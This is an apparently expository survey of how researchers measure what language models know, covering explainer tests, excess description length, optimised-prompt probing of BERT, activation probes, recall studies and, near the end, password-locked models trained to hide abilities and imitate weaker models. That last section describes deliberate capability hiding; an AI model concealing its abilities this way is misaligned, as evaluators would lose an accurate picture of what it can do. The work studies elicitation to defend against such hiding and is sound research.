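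They first gave a language model only the original text and the question, without the activations. On six kinds of factual question, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% this way, the same as LIT with activations and well above Patchscopes at 38%. Another model, Ministral, did better without activations than with either tool. They then trained a model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. This method matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question and came within eight percentage points on the other two. An explainer could therefore do well on these tests by recovering the text and answering from its own knowledge.

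Next, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people, so that it had facts the explainer lacked. When the facts fitted what a person's name suggested, LIT gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy fell to 3%. The explainer's answers fitted the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it had probably inferred them from the names. When they invented the people's attributes as well, both tools scored zero on every question.

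They also reversed the experiment, teaching invented facts to the explainer but not to the target. LIT still answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these correct answers may have been guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the explainer could have learned the invented values only from its own training.

The failures with the target's invented facts are harder to interpret. In a later version of the experiment, a linear probe trained directly on the target's activations was only 18% to 38% accurate on people who were not in its training data. These facts may have been hard for any tool to read from the activations, so a poor score doesn't prove that the explainers failed to use information that was there.

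Li and colleagues suggest testing explainers on questions that the target and the explainer answer differently when given the same text. If the explainer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably using them. This test would be valuable for a SmartVault explainer, which might reconstruct the footage from the predictor's activations and report what a person would conclude from it, as the human simulator does. But the test needs a target that states its own answer, and the predictor outputs only footage.

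## Counting the information that training adds

Control tasks show how much a probe or a fine-tuned model could have learned from its training examples, but not how much it actually learned. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring this in bits, as the amount of generalisable information that training moves from the examples into the model. If a model becomes good at a difficult task after taking in only a few bits, it probably already had most of what it needed.

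### Sending a model by sending its labels

The measure uses the same kind of code as Voita and Titov's probing method, with a language model in place of the probe. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob to have an identical copy. Sending the weights could take billions of bits. But Bob already has the original model and the training questions, and he and Alice have agreed on every detail of the training procedure, including the random seed, so he lacks only the answers, or labels.

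Alice sends these one at a time, again at −log₂ p bits each, where p is the probability that the current model gives the right answer. After each one, both train their copies on it in the same way, so the copies stay identical. Once Bob has all the answers, he can train on them again as many times as Alice did without further messages.

The cost of each answer is the model's loss on it just before training on it, so the length of Alice's whole message is the area under the loss curve for the first pass. Some of that length has nothing to do with learning, because even a very good model can't predict every answer with certainty. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract the number of bits that the final model would need for the same number of new answers. The result is the excess description length, or EDL:

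EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L,

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before training on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on test examples it has never seen.

### Two training runs

Suppose a model starts out guessing on four-way multiple-choice questions, so its loss is two bits per question. In one training run, the losses on five examples are 2, 1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 bits, and the final test loss is 0.1. Alice sends 3.4 bits in total, and subtracting 5 × 0.1 gives an EDL of 2.9 bits.

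In another run, the loss falls evenly from 2 to 0.1 bits over 1,000 examples, and the final test loss is again 0.1. The average loss is 1.05 bits, so Alice sends about 1,050 bits, and the EDL is about 950.

Both models go from guessing to giving the right answer a probability of about 93%, so testing them before and after training would not reveal any difference between them. But the 2.9 bits the first model took in can only pick out one of about seven alternatives. That seems too few to specify a skill like long division, so the first model probably had the skill already and training only selected which of a few things it should do. The second run looks like teaching, because the model improved only gradually and took in hundreds of times as much information.

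The runs also differ in how EDL per example changes as the training set grows. Suppose each run stops early, with a test loss equal to the loss the model would have had on the next example. In the first run, EDL per example is then 1.3 bits after two examples and 0.58 after five, and it keeps falling because further examples add nothing to the total. In the second run, it rises from 0.095 bits after 100 examples to 0.95 after 1,000. Donoway and colleagues use these patterns to distinguish elicitation, where EDL per example falls as the training set grows, from teaching, where it can rise first.

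But EDL per example stops rising once the model has learned the task. If the second run continued to 5,000 examples with a loss of 0.1, its EDL would stay at 950 bits and its EDL per example would drop to 0.19. Someone who tried only training sets of 1,000 examples or more would see a steady fall and might mistake teaching for elicitation. Even the first run has a brief rise, from 1 bit per example after one example to 1.3 after two, so the two patterns may differ mainly in when the peak comes.

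### Surplus description length

EDL is a variant of surplus description length (SDL), a measure introduced by Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They wanted to compare sets of activations by how easily a probe can learn a task from them. A tester chooses a loss ε that is good enough and adds up every later excess over it, assuming an unlimited supply of examples:

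SDL = Σ max(0, Lᵢ − ε),

where Lᵢ is the expected loss after training on i examples.

Fixing the target in advance matters because rankings based on ordinary code length can change with the amount of data. Whitney and colleagues trained part-of-speech probes on the three layers of ELMo. The bottom layer gave the shortest code with 461 examples but the longest with 474,838. SDL gave no ranking on the small dataset, only lower bounds, because no layer reached the target loss. On the large dataset, the middle layer had the lowest SDL, the top layer's was about two and a half times as high, and the bottom layer still hadn't reached the target.

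People who fine-tune models rarely have that much data, and they usually don't know the lowest loss the model could reach. EDL instead uses the test loss that the model did reach. If the second run stops after 100 examples, Alice has sent 190.5 bits and the test loss is still 1.81, so the EDL is only 9.5 bits. If we used a best possible loss of 0.1 instead, the surplus would be 180.5 bits, most of which Alice used to send answers that the model still can't predict. EDL leaves those bits out, so a low EDL can also result from failed training. It suggests elicitation only if the model improved a lot.

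Donoway and colleagues show that the two measures converge per example if training approaches the lowest possible loss as the dataset grows. The difference between their totals can still grow. If the remaining gap in loss shrinks as 1/√n, it is 0.001 bits per example after a million examples, or 1,000 bits in total.

EDL is also not a strict count of the information in the trained weights. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same quantity, the area under the loss curve above the final loss, to estimate how much structure a network learns from a dataset. The paper explains that this is a heuristic. Alice's message gives an upper bound on the information in the labels and the model together, and the final model's loss gives an upper bound on the information in the labels once the model is known. Subtracting the second from the first need not give an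 upper or lower bound on the information in the model.

They also developed a stricter code, in which a student model learns from synthetic examples sampled from a teacher model, and the message only has to encode the difference between the two models' predictions. The simple estimate was typically several times larger, although the two methods mostly ranked datasets in a similar order. With an error of that size, 3 bits could still be distinguished from 950, but the error would matter a great deal for a budget of 300 bits.

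### Random labels and answer formats

Donoway and colleagues use five toy models to correct common mistakes about information in learning. One mistake is to assume that a model that trained for a long time must have absorbed a lot of information. Suppose the labels are 1,000 coin flips. Alice has to send 1,000 bits, and the final model still needs one bit for each new flip, so the EDL is zero. This holds even if the model has memorised all 1,000 training labels, because they don't help it predict new ones.

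Hewitt and Liang's arbitrary tags are different, because each word keeps its tag in the test sentences. Learning the tags therefore lowers the test loss and produces a positive EDL.

The EDL for coin flips is zero only if the model starts with sensible guesses. Suppose a language model at first gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of 1/4 each and spreads the other half over irrelevant words. Encoding each label then takes two bits until the model learns to use only the two permitted words, after which it takes one. The EDL is therefore positive, even though the model has learned nothing about the coin.

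This is a simple case of learning the answer format, which another toy model covers. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" may have a higher loss on the wording than on the number. If the wording added ten bits to the loss on the first example of the five-example run, and nothing afterwards, the EDL would be 12.9 bits instead of 2.9. In a teaching run, the model usually learns the format first. EDL per example then falls, and rises again only when the model starts to acquire the ability, so an experiment that ended too soon could look like elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that contain the answer, or teaching the format beforehand.

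### One example can settle the rule

A yes-or-no label can convey at most one bit on average, but an unexpected label can convey more. Suppose a learner assigns equal probability to eight rules, and only one of them gives "yes" for a certain input. The learner then gives "yes" a probability of 1/8, so a "yes" label takes three bits to encode. That label also eliminates the other seven rules. If the remaining rule predicts everything correctly, the test loss is zero and the EDL is three bits, however many future inputs the rule is used on.

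Donoway and colleagues state the result a little differently, saying that with k possible labels and m possible rules, the example adds log₂ k bits to EDL and removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. But they assume that exactly one rule fits the label and that the same number of rules predict each label. Both assumptions can hold only if k = m, which makes the two figures equal.

They explain successful elicitation from a single example by proposing that a pre-trained model may have several abilities that could apply to a task, and that one example can be enough to show which to use.

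How much information training must add depends on what the model can already do, as cellular automata show. In an elementary cellular automaton, a fixed rule sets the next state of each cell in a row from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to name one. A model that could already simulate all of them would need at most eight bits to start making correct predictions.

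Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps of one rule. With rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the loss quickly fell to its minimum, and the area above the final loss was small. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the area was large. The models had to learn a lot to predict the results of a rule that takes only eight bits to specify. With rule 30, the models made no progress, so the area was close to zero, as it would be for random labels. Rule 30 is just as short, but its results are too hard for such a model to predict.

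### Rare cases and isolated facts

EDL depends on average test loss, so a rule that applies only in rare cases barely affects it. If learning the rule lowers the loss by Δ bits on a fraction π of the questions, the average loss falls by π × Δ. Suppose 1% of the questions in a chemistry dataset concern one dangerous procedure, and training lowers the loss on each of those by two bits. The average loss falls by only 0.02 bits. In a training set of 1,000 examples, about ten would concern the procedure, and they could add at most about 20 bits to the EDL. An evaluator who cares about that procedure should measure EDL on those questions alone.

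Another toy model concerns a task that requires many separate pieces of knowledge. Suppose there are 1,000 independent facts and each training example states one of them, chosen at random. The model learns a fact perfectly the first time it sees it, which cuts its loss on that fact from two bits to zero. For K facts and a saving of Δ bits each, Donoway and colleagues derive an average EDL of about

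KΔ × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)].

Here are the results for K = 1,000 and Δ = 2:

| Training examples | Facts learned | Information in those facts | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 bits | 0.1 bits | 0.01 |
| 100 | 95 | 190 bits | 9.4 bits | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,264 bits | 528 bits | 0.53 |
| 1,790 | 833 | 1,666 bits | 1,068 bits | 0.60 |
| 5,000 | 993 | 1,987 bits | 1,919 bits | 0.38 |
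| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 bits | 1,999 bits | 0.20 |

EDL per example rises until there have been about 1.8 examples per fact and then falls, which is the teaching pattern. But the first two rows also show a serious limitation of EDL. After 100 examples, the model has learned about 95 facts, and Alice has sent about 190 bits. More than 90% of the test questions concern other facts, so the test loss is still 1.81 bits. Calculating EDL means subtracting 100 times that loss, or 181 bits, which is nearly everything she sent.

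The model has still stored those 190 bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) count stored facts, such as the capital of the United States being Washington, D.C., and estimate that language models can store two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Such facts use up storage whether or not they help with anything else, while EDL counts them only to the extent that they improve the average answer on the test.

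The tester could restrict the test to the 95 facts the model has seen. EDL would then be about 190 bits, but the questions would no longer be new. For a single fact, EDL is close to zero if the test covers other facts and a few bits at most if it repeats the same one. Reminding a model of a fact it had already stored would give an equally low EDL, so EDL can't show whether training brought out an isolated fact or taught it.

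### Experiments with and without prior knowledge

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to real language models. Its tasks include arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. According to Donoway and colleagues' summary of the experiments, the models include Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, as well as TinyStories-1B, which was presumably trained on the TinyStories collection of simple children's stories.

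During elicitation, EDL per token fell steadily as the dataset grew, whereas during teaching it rose at first. Both patterns appeared across these models and across arithmetic and reasoning tasks. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. This fits the finding in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* that training a few random parameters can close much of a performance gap. When the experimenters shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero, so the positive values did not come from training effort alone.

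Those comparisons still require someone to decide which abilities a model had beforehand. A further experiment avoided this problem by changing what the model knew. The experimenters first taught it a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, and then measured EDL on a target task that used the skill. This earlier training changed the result on the target task from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern, and the task took roughly 10 to 100 times less information.

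This is good evidence that prior knowledge lowers EDL. It is weaker evidence that a low EDL indicates prior knowledge, because multiplication is hard to learn from a few examples. A skill that is easy to learn might have a low EDL even in a model that lacked it before training.

The experiments also tested when a small adapter, such as LoRA, falls behind full fine-tuning. Performance dropped significantly once EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter in elicitation, or somewhat more than 1 bit in teaching. For an adapter with 3 million parameters, that is 30,000 to 300,000 bits in elicitation and over 3 million in teaching. The teaching threshold is similar in magnitude to Allen-Zhu and Li's two bits per parameter. The elicitation threshold is harder to explain as a storage limit, since adapters could absorb far more when they were learning something new. Donoway and colleagues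 say the theoretical basis for both thresholds is still an open question.

### The training procedure and simple rules

The same model and data can give very different values of EDL. If the learning rate is very low, the loss might stay near 2 bits per example throughout the first pass over 1,000 examples and reach 0.1 only after many more passes. The EDL would then be about 2,000 − 100 = 1,900 bits, whether or not the model already had the skill.

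Batch size also affects EDL. Training normally updates the model after a batch of examples instead of after each one, so Alice has to encode the whole batch with the old model. Suppose one example would be enough to reduce the loss from 2 bits to 0.1, but the batch contains 32. The EDL is then 32 × (2 − 0.1) = 60.8 bits, compared with 1.9 bits if the model were updated after each example. Training for too long can make EDL negative. If overfitting raised the final test loss in the five-example run to 0.9 bits, the EDL would be 3.4 − 4.5 = −1.1 bits, although the model had presumably stored more about its training examples.

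Donoway and colleagues regard this dependence as meaningful, because some procedures extract information more efficiently than others. But it also makes a high EDL weak evidence that training taught the model something it didn't already know, since a better procedure might have needed much less information. Small EDLs are also hard to measure with large datasets. With 1,000 examples, an error of 0.01 bits in the test loss changes the EDL by 10 bits, over three times the total for the five-example run.

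Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) had similar difficulties in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, where they used Alice and Bob's code to study datasets. The message length varied with the order of the examples and the random seed, so they averaged over five seeds. In some experiments they also trained several kinds of model and let Alice use whichever gave the shortest code for each block of labels. Choosing among M models adds log₂ M bits per block. Even so, they compared code lengths only with others from the same learning algorithm and did not interpret the absolute numbers.

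The same precaution would help with EDL. A tester could run the same training on a second model that is known to lack the ability but is otherwise as similar as possible. If the first model needs 3 bits and the second needs 950, the first probably had some of the ability before training. If both need 3 bits, the task was easy to teach.

This comparison matters most for simple rules. Suppose someone invents a task in which the right answer is always the second-to-last word of the question. A good language model might work this out from one or two examples, with an EDL of a few bits, even if nobody had set such a task before. The EDL would be the same whether we say the examples elicited an ability to find words by position or taught a new rule made from familiar parts.

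EDL also doesn't count what the model learns from the questions, because Bob has the questions from the start. If the questions include the rules of the newly invented card game, a capable model could therefore learn the game with an EDL close to zero.

Nobody could measure EDL for the SmartVault's undetectable tampering at all, because that takes truthful labels.

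## Optimised prompts and factual recall

A prompt can lead a model to give a correct fact that was not already in the model, even though the prompt changes none of the weights. If people choose a prompt by testing it on known facts, it can pick up patterns in those facts, and these patterns can produce correct answers to questions that nobody used in choosing the prompt.

### Filling in the blank

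*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test in which a language model completes sentences such as "Dante was born in ___". Each fact consists of a subject (Dante), a relation (place of birth) and an object (Florence). Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation and had the model rank about 21,000 words for the blank. By their definition, the model knows a fact if it ranks the right word first. Later work used the largest part of LAMA, which has 34,039 facts covering 41 relations.

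BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, got 31.1% of these right. This score may understate its knowledge. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the larger version ranked "dogs" above "dog", which counted as a mistake. The right word was among BERT's top ten predictions for around 60% of the facts.

The wording of the template matters too. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of DirectX, a Microsoft product. BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with "Intel", but "DirectX is created by ___" with "Microsoft". The first answer alone would have suggested that BERT didn't know who made DirectX. Because a better template might elicit more, Petroni and colleagues treat a LAMA score as a lower bound on what a model knows.

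### The search for better prompts

Jiang and colleagues tried to raise this lower bound by finding better templates automatically. They took Wikipedia sentences that contained both the subject and object of a known fact, and turned the words connecting them into templates. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. For each relation, they kept the template that worked best on a separate set of facts. This raised BERT-base's score to 34.1%, and combining answers from many templates raised it to 39.6%.

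*AutoPrompt* (2020) no longer required prompts to make sense. Its algorithm puts a few placeholder tokens next to the subject and repeatedly replaces one of them with whichever token seems likely to help most on the training facts. For country of citizenship, it produced a prompt containing "badminton pieces internationally representing". Its prompts scored 42.2%.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, replaced the prompt's wording with trained vectors. Their method, OptiPrompt, freezes BERT and trains a few input vectors of 768 numbers each, using 800 facts per relation. The best version started from the vectors for the words in Petroni and colleagues' templates and scored 48.6%.

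The table gives each method's score with BERT-base. The last column gives scores on a harder version of the test, which leaves out facts that can be guessed from a name, such as the birthplace of someone with a typically Italian name.

| Prompt | All facts | Without helpful names |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the relation's most common answer) | 22.0% | 23.8% |
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 21.8% |
| Mined or paraphrased (best single prompt) | 34.1% | 28.7% |
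| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 31.3% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 38.4% |

BERT-base has only 110 million parameters, so these scores are now outdated. But they raise a question that applies to any model. Did BERT know about 50% more facts than the hand-written prompts had shown, or did the later prompts supply some of the answers?

### How a trained prompt can supply answers

One LAMA relation is native language. It has 977 people, and French is the right answer for about 60% of them.

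Suppose that a model knows nothing about any of these people, and someone trains prompt vectors on 800 others, most of whom also speak French. Making "French" more likely for everyone helps with most of the examples, so training soon produces a prompt that makes the model always answer "French". With this prompt, the model answers about 60% of the test questions correctly, even though no test fact was in the training set and the model still knows nothing about anyone's native language.

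Now suppose that the model knows the answer for a share k of the people, and that the prompt makes it answer "French" for the rest. If French is equally common in both groups, the expected score is

k + (1 − k) × 0.6.

A model that knew 40% of the answers would score 76%.

BERT scored 72.2% on this relation with the hand-written prompt and 86.8% with OptiPrompt. The formula gives 86.8% if BERT knew about 67% of the answers. If it knew the same 67% with the hand-written prompt but guessed correctly for only 16% of the other people, it would have scored 72.2%. Better guessing could therefore explain the whole improvement.

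Training can also teach rules that work better than always guessing the most common answer. Zhong and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the training facts, using only the words in each subject's name and no language model. It named the right manufacturer for 62.0% of products, while always guessing the most common manufacturer was right for only 8.9%. Many product names contain the maker's name, as "BMW M Coupe" does. For the relation "member of", the classifier scored 59.6%, compared with 2.2% for the most common answer, apparently because it had learned that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

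Some of the information a prompt gains from training is harmless. When OptiPrompt vectors start out random, training has to encode which relation the test is about, information that a worded question would also give. But the same training facts that convey the relation also contain hints about the answers.

### Resetting the network

Zhong and colleagues checked how much the training facts could supply by themselves. In one control, they gave all of BERT's weights random values, so that it had no knowledge to elicit. In another, they randomised only the vectors that represent words and kept the other layers. They then searched for prompts as before, and also tried fine-tuning the whole network. Averaging their scores for the 41 relations gives:

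| Network | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights random | 0% | 17% | 21% |
| Only word vectors random | 4% | 20% | 26% |

OptiPrompt got nearly all its correct answers from the fully random network by making it give the most common answer. For native language, it scored 60.1%, exactly the share of French speakers.

As with the trained prefix for GPT-2, AutoPrompt's 0% on a random network proves little, because such a network is hard to steer. For six relations, AutoPrompt found prompts that made the real BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts, which includes the words "explorers voting municipal", made BERT answer "bishop" for every person whose position the test asked about. Readable prompts can also push BERT towards one answer. Jiang and colleagues' search changed "has the position of" to "has the position of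 a", which raised the share of people BERT called a bishop from 9.5% to 50.9%. The true share was 27.3%.

Because the real BERT is easier to steer, Zhong and colleagues also split the test facts into easy and hard ones. The 10,546 easy facts were those that the name-based classifier or either of the fine-tuned random networks got right. The other 23,493 were hard.

| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
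|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Mined or paraphrased | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

OptiPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 17.5 percentage points on the whole test but by only 8.7, about half as much, on the hard facts. AutoPrompt's lead shrinks from 11.1 points to 2.4, about a fifth of its original size.

For native language, OptiPrompt got about 144 more people right than the hand-written prompt did, but only about ten of them were among the hard facts. AutoPrompt raised the overall score from 72.2% to 79.7% but lowered the score on hard facts from 64.4% to 48.9%. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that AutoPrompt had uncovered more of BERT's knowledge.

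Like a probe's selectivity, the split is more useful as a warning than as a measurement, because it doesn't cleanly separate recalled facts from guessed ones. BERT may be recalling that BMW makes the BMW E9, even though a simple classifier can guess it. And a prompt optimised with the real BERT may pick up patterns that the classifier and the random networks missed, so some correct answers to hard facts may still come from the training set.

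Other researchers raised the same concern. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (2021), by Cao and colleagues, analysed how prompts bias a model's answers and how far models rely on knowing what type of answer to give, according to the summary in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022). *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey that draws on Cao and colleagues' work, suggests that optimised prompts may do better because they resemble the text the model was trained on, which would mean that they had helped the model recall something, or because they overfit the distribution of facts in the test, which would not.

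### What prompt length can show

*What's the Magic Word?* (2023) shows that short prompts can make language models produce nearly arbitrary tokens. This is a serious problem for a definition under which a model counts as knowing a fact if a short enough prompt makes it give the answer. Someone who already has the answer can search for a prompt that produces it, and can often do the same for a wrong answer.

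This is possible because a single token can specify any answer on the test, just as one bit can answer a yes-or-no question. Picking one word from LAMA's list of 21,000 takes about 14.4 bits, and one token from BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 can convey about 14.9.

Testing one prompt on many facts helps here too, because the prompt is too short to hold all the answers. Five AutoPrompt tokens can convey at most about 75 bits, while just recording which of the 977 people speak French would take about 950 bits. But the prompt can easily contain the word "French", and answering "French" for everyone is correct for 60% of them.

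Even if a prompt scores well above 60%, the model may not be recalling the fact in question. A model that has never come across Jan van Krimpen might still guess from the "van" in his name that his native language is Dutch. That guess uses knowledge about names from pre-training rather than knowledge about him.

Results from trained vectors call for more caution than results from prompts made of words, because the vectors could store the answers themselves. Five vectors contain 3,840 numbers, and experiments that stored whole passages in a single vector suggest that this could be enough to hold every answer. Zhong and colleagues rule this out by testing only on facts outside the vectors' training set.

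### Ranking answers instead of producing them

LAMA counts only a model's first choice. *Inside-Out*, the study that found a 40% gap between internal and visible knowledge, measures how well the model ranks all the plausible answers. For a question q, a scoring method S gives each candidate answer a number. The model's knowledge of the answer, relative to S, is

K = (number of right–wrong pairs in which S scores the right answer higher) / (number of right–wrong pairs).

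One of the questions was which company made the Volvo B58, a bus. The experimenters had two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, including "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma 2 9B would generate them put the right answer first in only three pairs. Ranking them by the probability that the model would call them true, when asked, did so in five, and ranking them with a linear probe on its activations did so in all eight.

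The study applied this to about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. The gap between the probe and the best visible score ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Eliciting these answers by sampling would take an impractical number of attempts. The probe can recognise them with little compute, but only after someone has put them on the list of candidates.

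The probe learned from about 2,000 other questions, mostly ones that the model could already answer, to teach it to recognise correctness rather than new facts. Keeping the questions separate doesn't rule out the shortcuts that OptiPrompt found, though. For two of the four relations, manufacturer and record label, a fine-tuned random network could guess many of LAMA's answers, and a probe might have learned that certain labels are often right.

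Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" every time, though only half of the conclusions were valid. A probe ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time, because "yes" always scored higher but usually by more when it was the right answer.

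Villuri and colleagues then required a larger lead before counting an answer as "yes", which raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting the required lead at the median worked equally well and needed no labelled examples, only the information that half the conclusions were valid. For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, the probe ranked conclusions only about one percentage point better than the model's own scores did. These models count as knowing which conclusions were valid under almost any cost-based definition.

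Moving a threshold doesn't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, however, because it changes which answers count as "yes" but not how they are ranked, and *Inside-Out* compares rankings. *Inside-Out* also already included the model's probability of calling an answer true in its measure of visible knowledge. The two studies' results may differ because *Inside-Out* tested obscure facts and the other study tested logic.

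A probe might also succeed by detecting how hard a question is, which it could do equally well from another model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model generally did about as well as probes on the model itself. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so predicting whether one would be correct largely predicted the other. On factual questions where they differed, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%, though they had none on maths problems. This is some evidence that a model's activations contain information about its own memory, but the effect is much smaller than the probes' accuracy would suggest.

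### Recall in larger models

The models in *Inside-Out* had at most 9 billion parameters. For larger ones whose activations are not public, researchers have to rely on prompts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first show at the Boardwalk club. They distinguish two conditions:

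- A model *encodes* a fact if it usually gives the right answer after reading the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears.
- A model *knows* a fact if it usually answers each of four questions correctly without the passage. Two ask where Oasis played first, for example, and two ask who first played at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models at the time, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without step-by-step reasoning, they still failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Even with reasoning, they failed to recall 11% to 12%. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that the model did not encode fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but many of the newly encoded facts remained hard to recall.

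The encoding test is a lenient form of elicitation because its passages, which average 116 words, can narrow down the possible answers, even though Calderon and colleagues chose answers they judged hard to guess. Each passage also comes from the document that states the fact, so investigators can use this method only for facts they can already look up.

Reasoning is a smaller form of help because it needs no information from outside the model. In models built for reasoning, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they encoded but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they did not encode. This difference suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find stored facts, but a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to work out the answer.

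Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning brings out answers to simple factual questions that are otherwise practically unreachable. But if a model invents false facts along the way, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models don't by default reason about such questions as well as they could, and reinforcement learning can improve their reasoning. A test with ordinary reasoning may therefore still underestimate what a model knows.

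Sok, Yeom and colleagues (*On the Tip of the Tongue*, 2026) gave models a much smaller hint, the first token of the right answer. Across 16 models with between 270 million and 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had more than one token. But the hint also narrows down the answer. Someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without having known it.

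To test for this, Sok and colleagues took questions where the right first token was not among the model's likely choices. As a hint, they gave the model either that token or a wrong one that had been about equally likely and began an answer of the same type, such as "L" for London. The four models usually changed their answer after either hint, but they continued more confidently from the right hint in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%. This is modest evidence that the models had information about the right answer beyond what the hint contained.

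The models could rarely use this information without help. When Sok and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it was most confident about, its accuracy improved only a little, because it was usually more confident in its own wrong answer. The hint works far better, but only someone who already has the right answer can give it.

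## Tests on models with hidden, erased or never-learned knowledge

If fifty examples make a model state a fact, researchers normally can't look up whether it already knew that fact. They can test whether a low elicitation cost indicates prior knowledge by using models whose history they control. They can hide an ability that they know a model has, try to erase it, or train a new model on text that leaves the subject out.

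### Abilities behind a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. For programming, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to restore the good answers without the password.

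They say that a model has an ability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. A prompt asking for the work of a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not. This definition is about as vague as the Codex one, but the vagueness doesn't matter here because a password obviously doesn't teach a model to program.

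Three of the tasks required long answers: writing programs, solving maths problems and explaining faults in code. On these tasks, fine-tuning on a single good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 answers did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, needed a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because long answers are more informative and harder to memorise. These numbers are all below Finnveden's limit of 1,000 demonstrations, so by his test the models would correctly count as having the abilities.

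Demonstrations in one area also restored performance in others. When a model had both its programming and its maths locked, examples of one improved the other. This happened even when each had its own password, although separate passwords made the locks weaker. Maths solutions don't teach a model to write programs, so the improvement is good evidence that the programming ability was already there.

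The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Training on solutions written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised performance above Llama's own level, but it stayed well below the level reached with the password, no matter how many solutions were used. Training on good demonstrations also did not fully restore the model's ability to explain faults in code, probably because the model could not imitate them well. Answers from a copy of the model without the lock worked much better, but someone testing for a real hidden ability wouldn't have such a copy.

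Greenblatt and colleagues also tried elicitation without demonstrations, using only a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one method, the locked model made 640 attempts, training reinforced 64 of the best, and the process repeated 50 times, for 32,000 attempts in total. This recovered most of the ability to program and to explain faults if the locked model's visible answers were good enough to begin with. It worked less well for maths when the locked model imitated a very weak model, because there were few correct attempts to reinforce. When the lock made the model output random tokens, scoring did not restore the ability at all, so a tester who had only scores would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked it.

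Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared elicitation methods on password-locked models and on a second type designed to be more resistant. On multiple-choice questions, prompting revealed the true ability of both types, while steering, which alters a model's activations as it runs, did not. On programming, only fine-tuning worked on the resistant type, so some ways of hiding an ability make it harder to elicit. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever testers can use it. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, prompts with worked examples did not unlock the models, so whether prompting is enough depends on how the ability was hidden as well as on the task.

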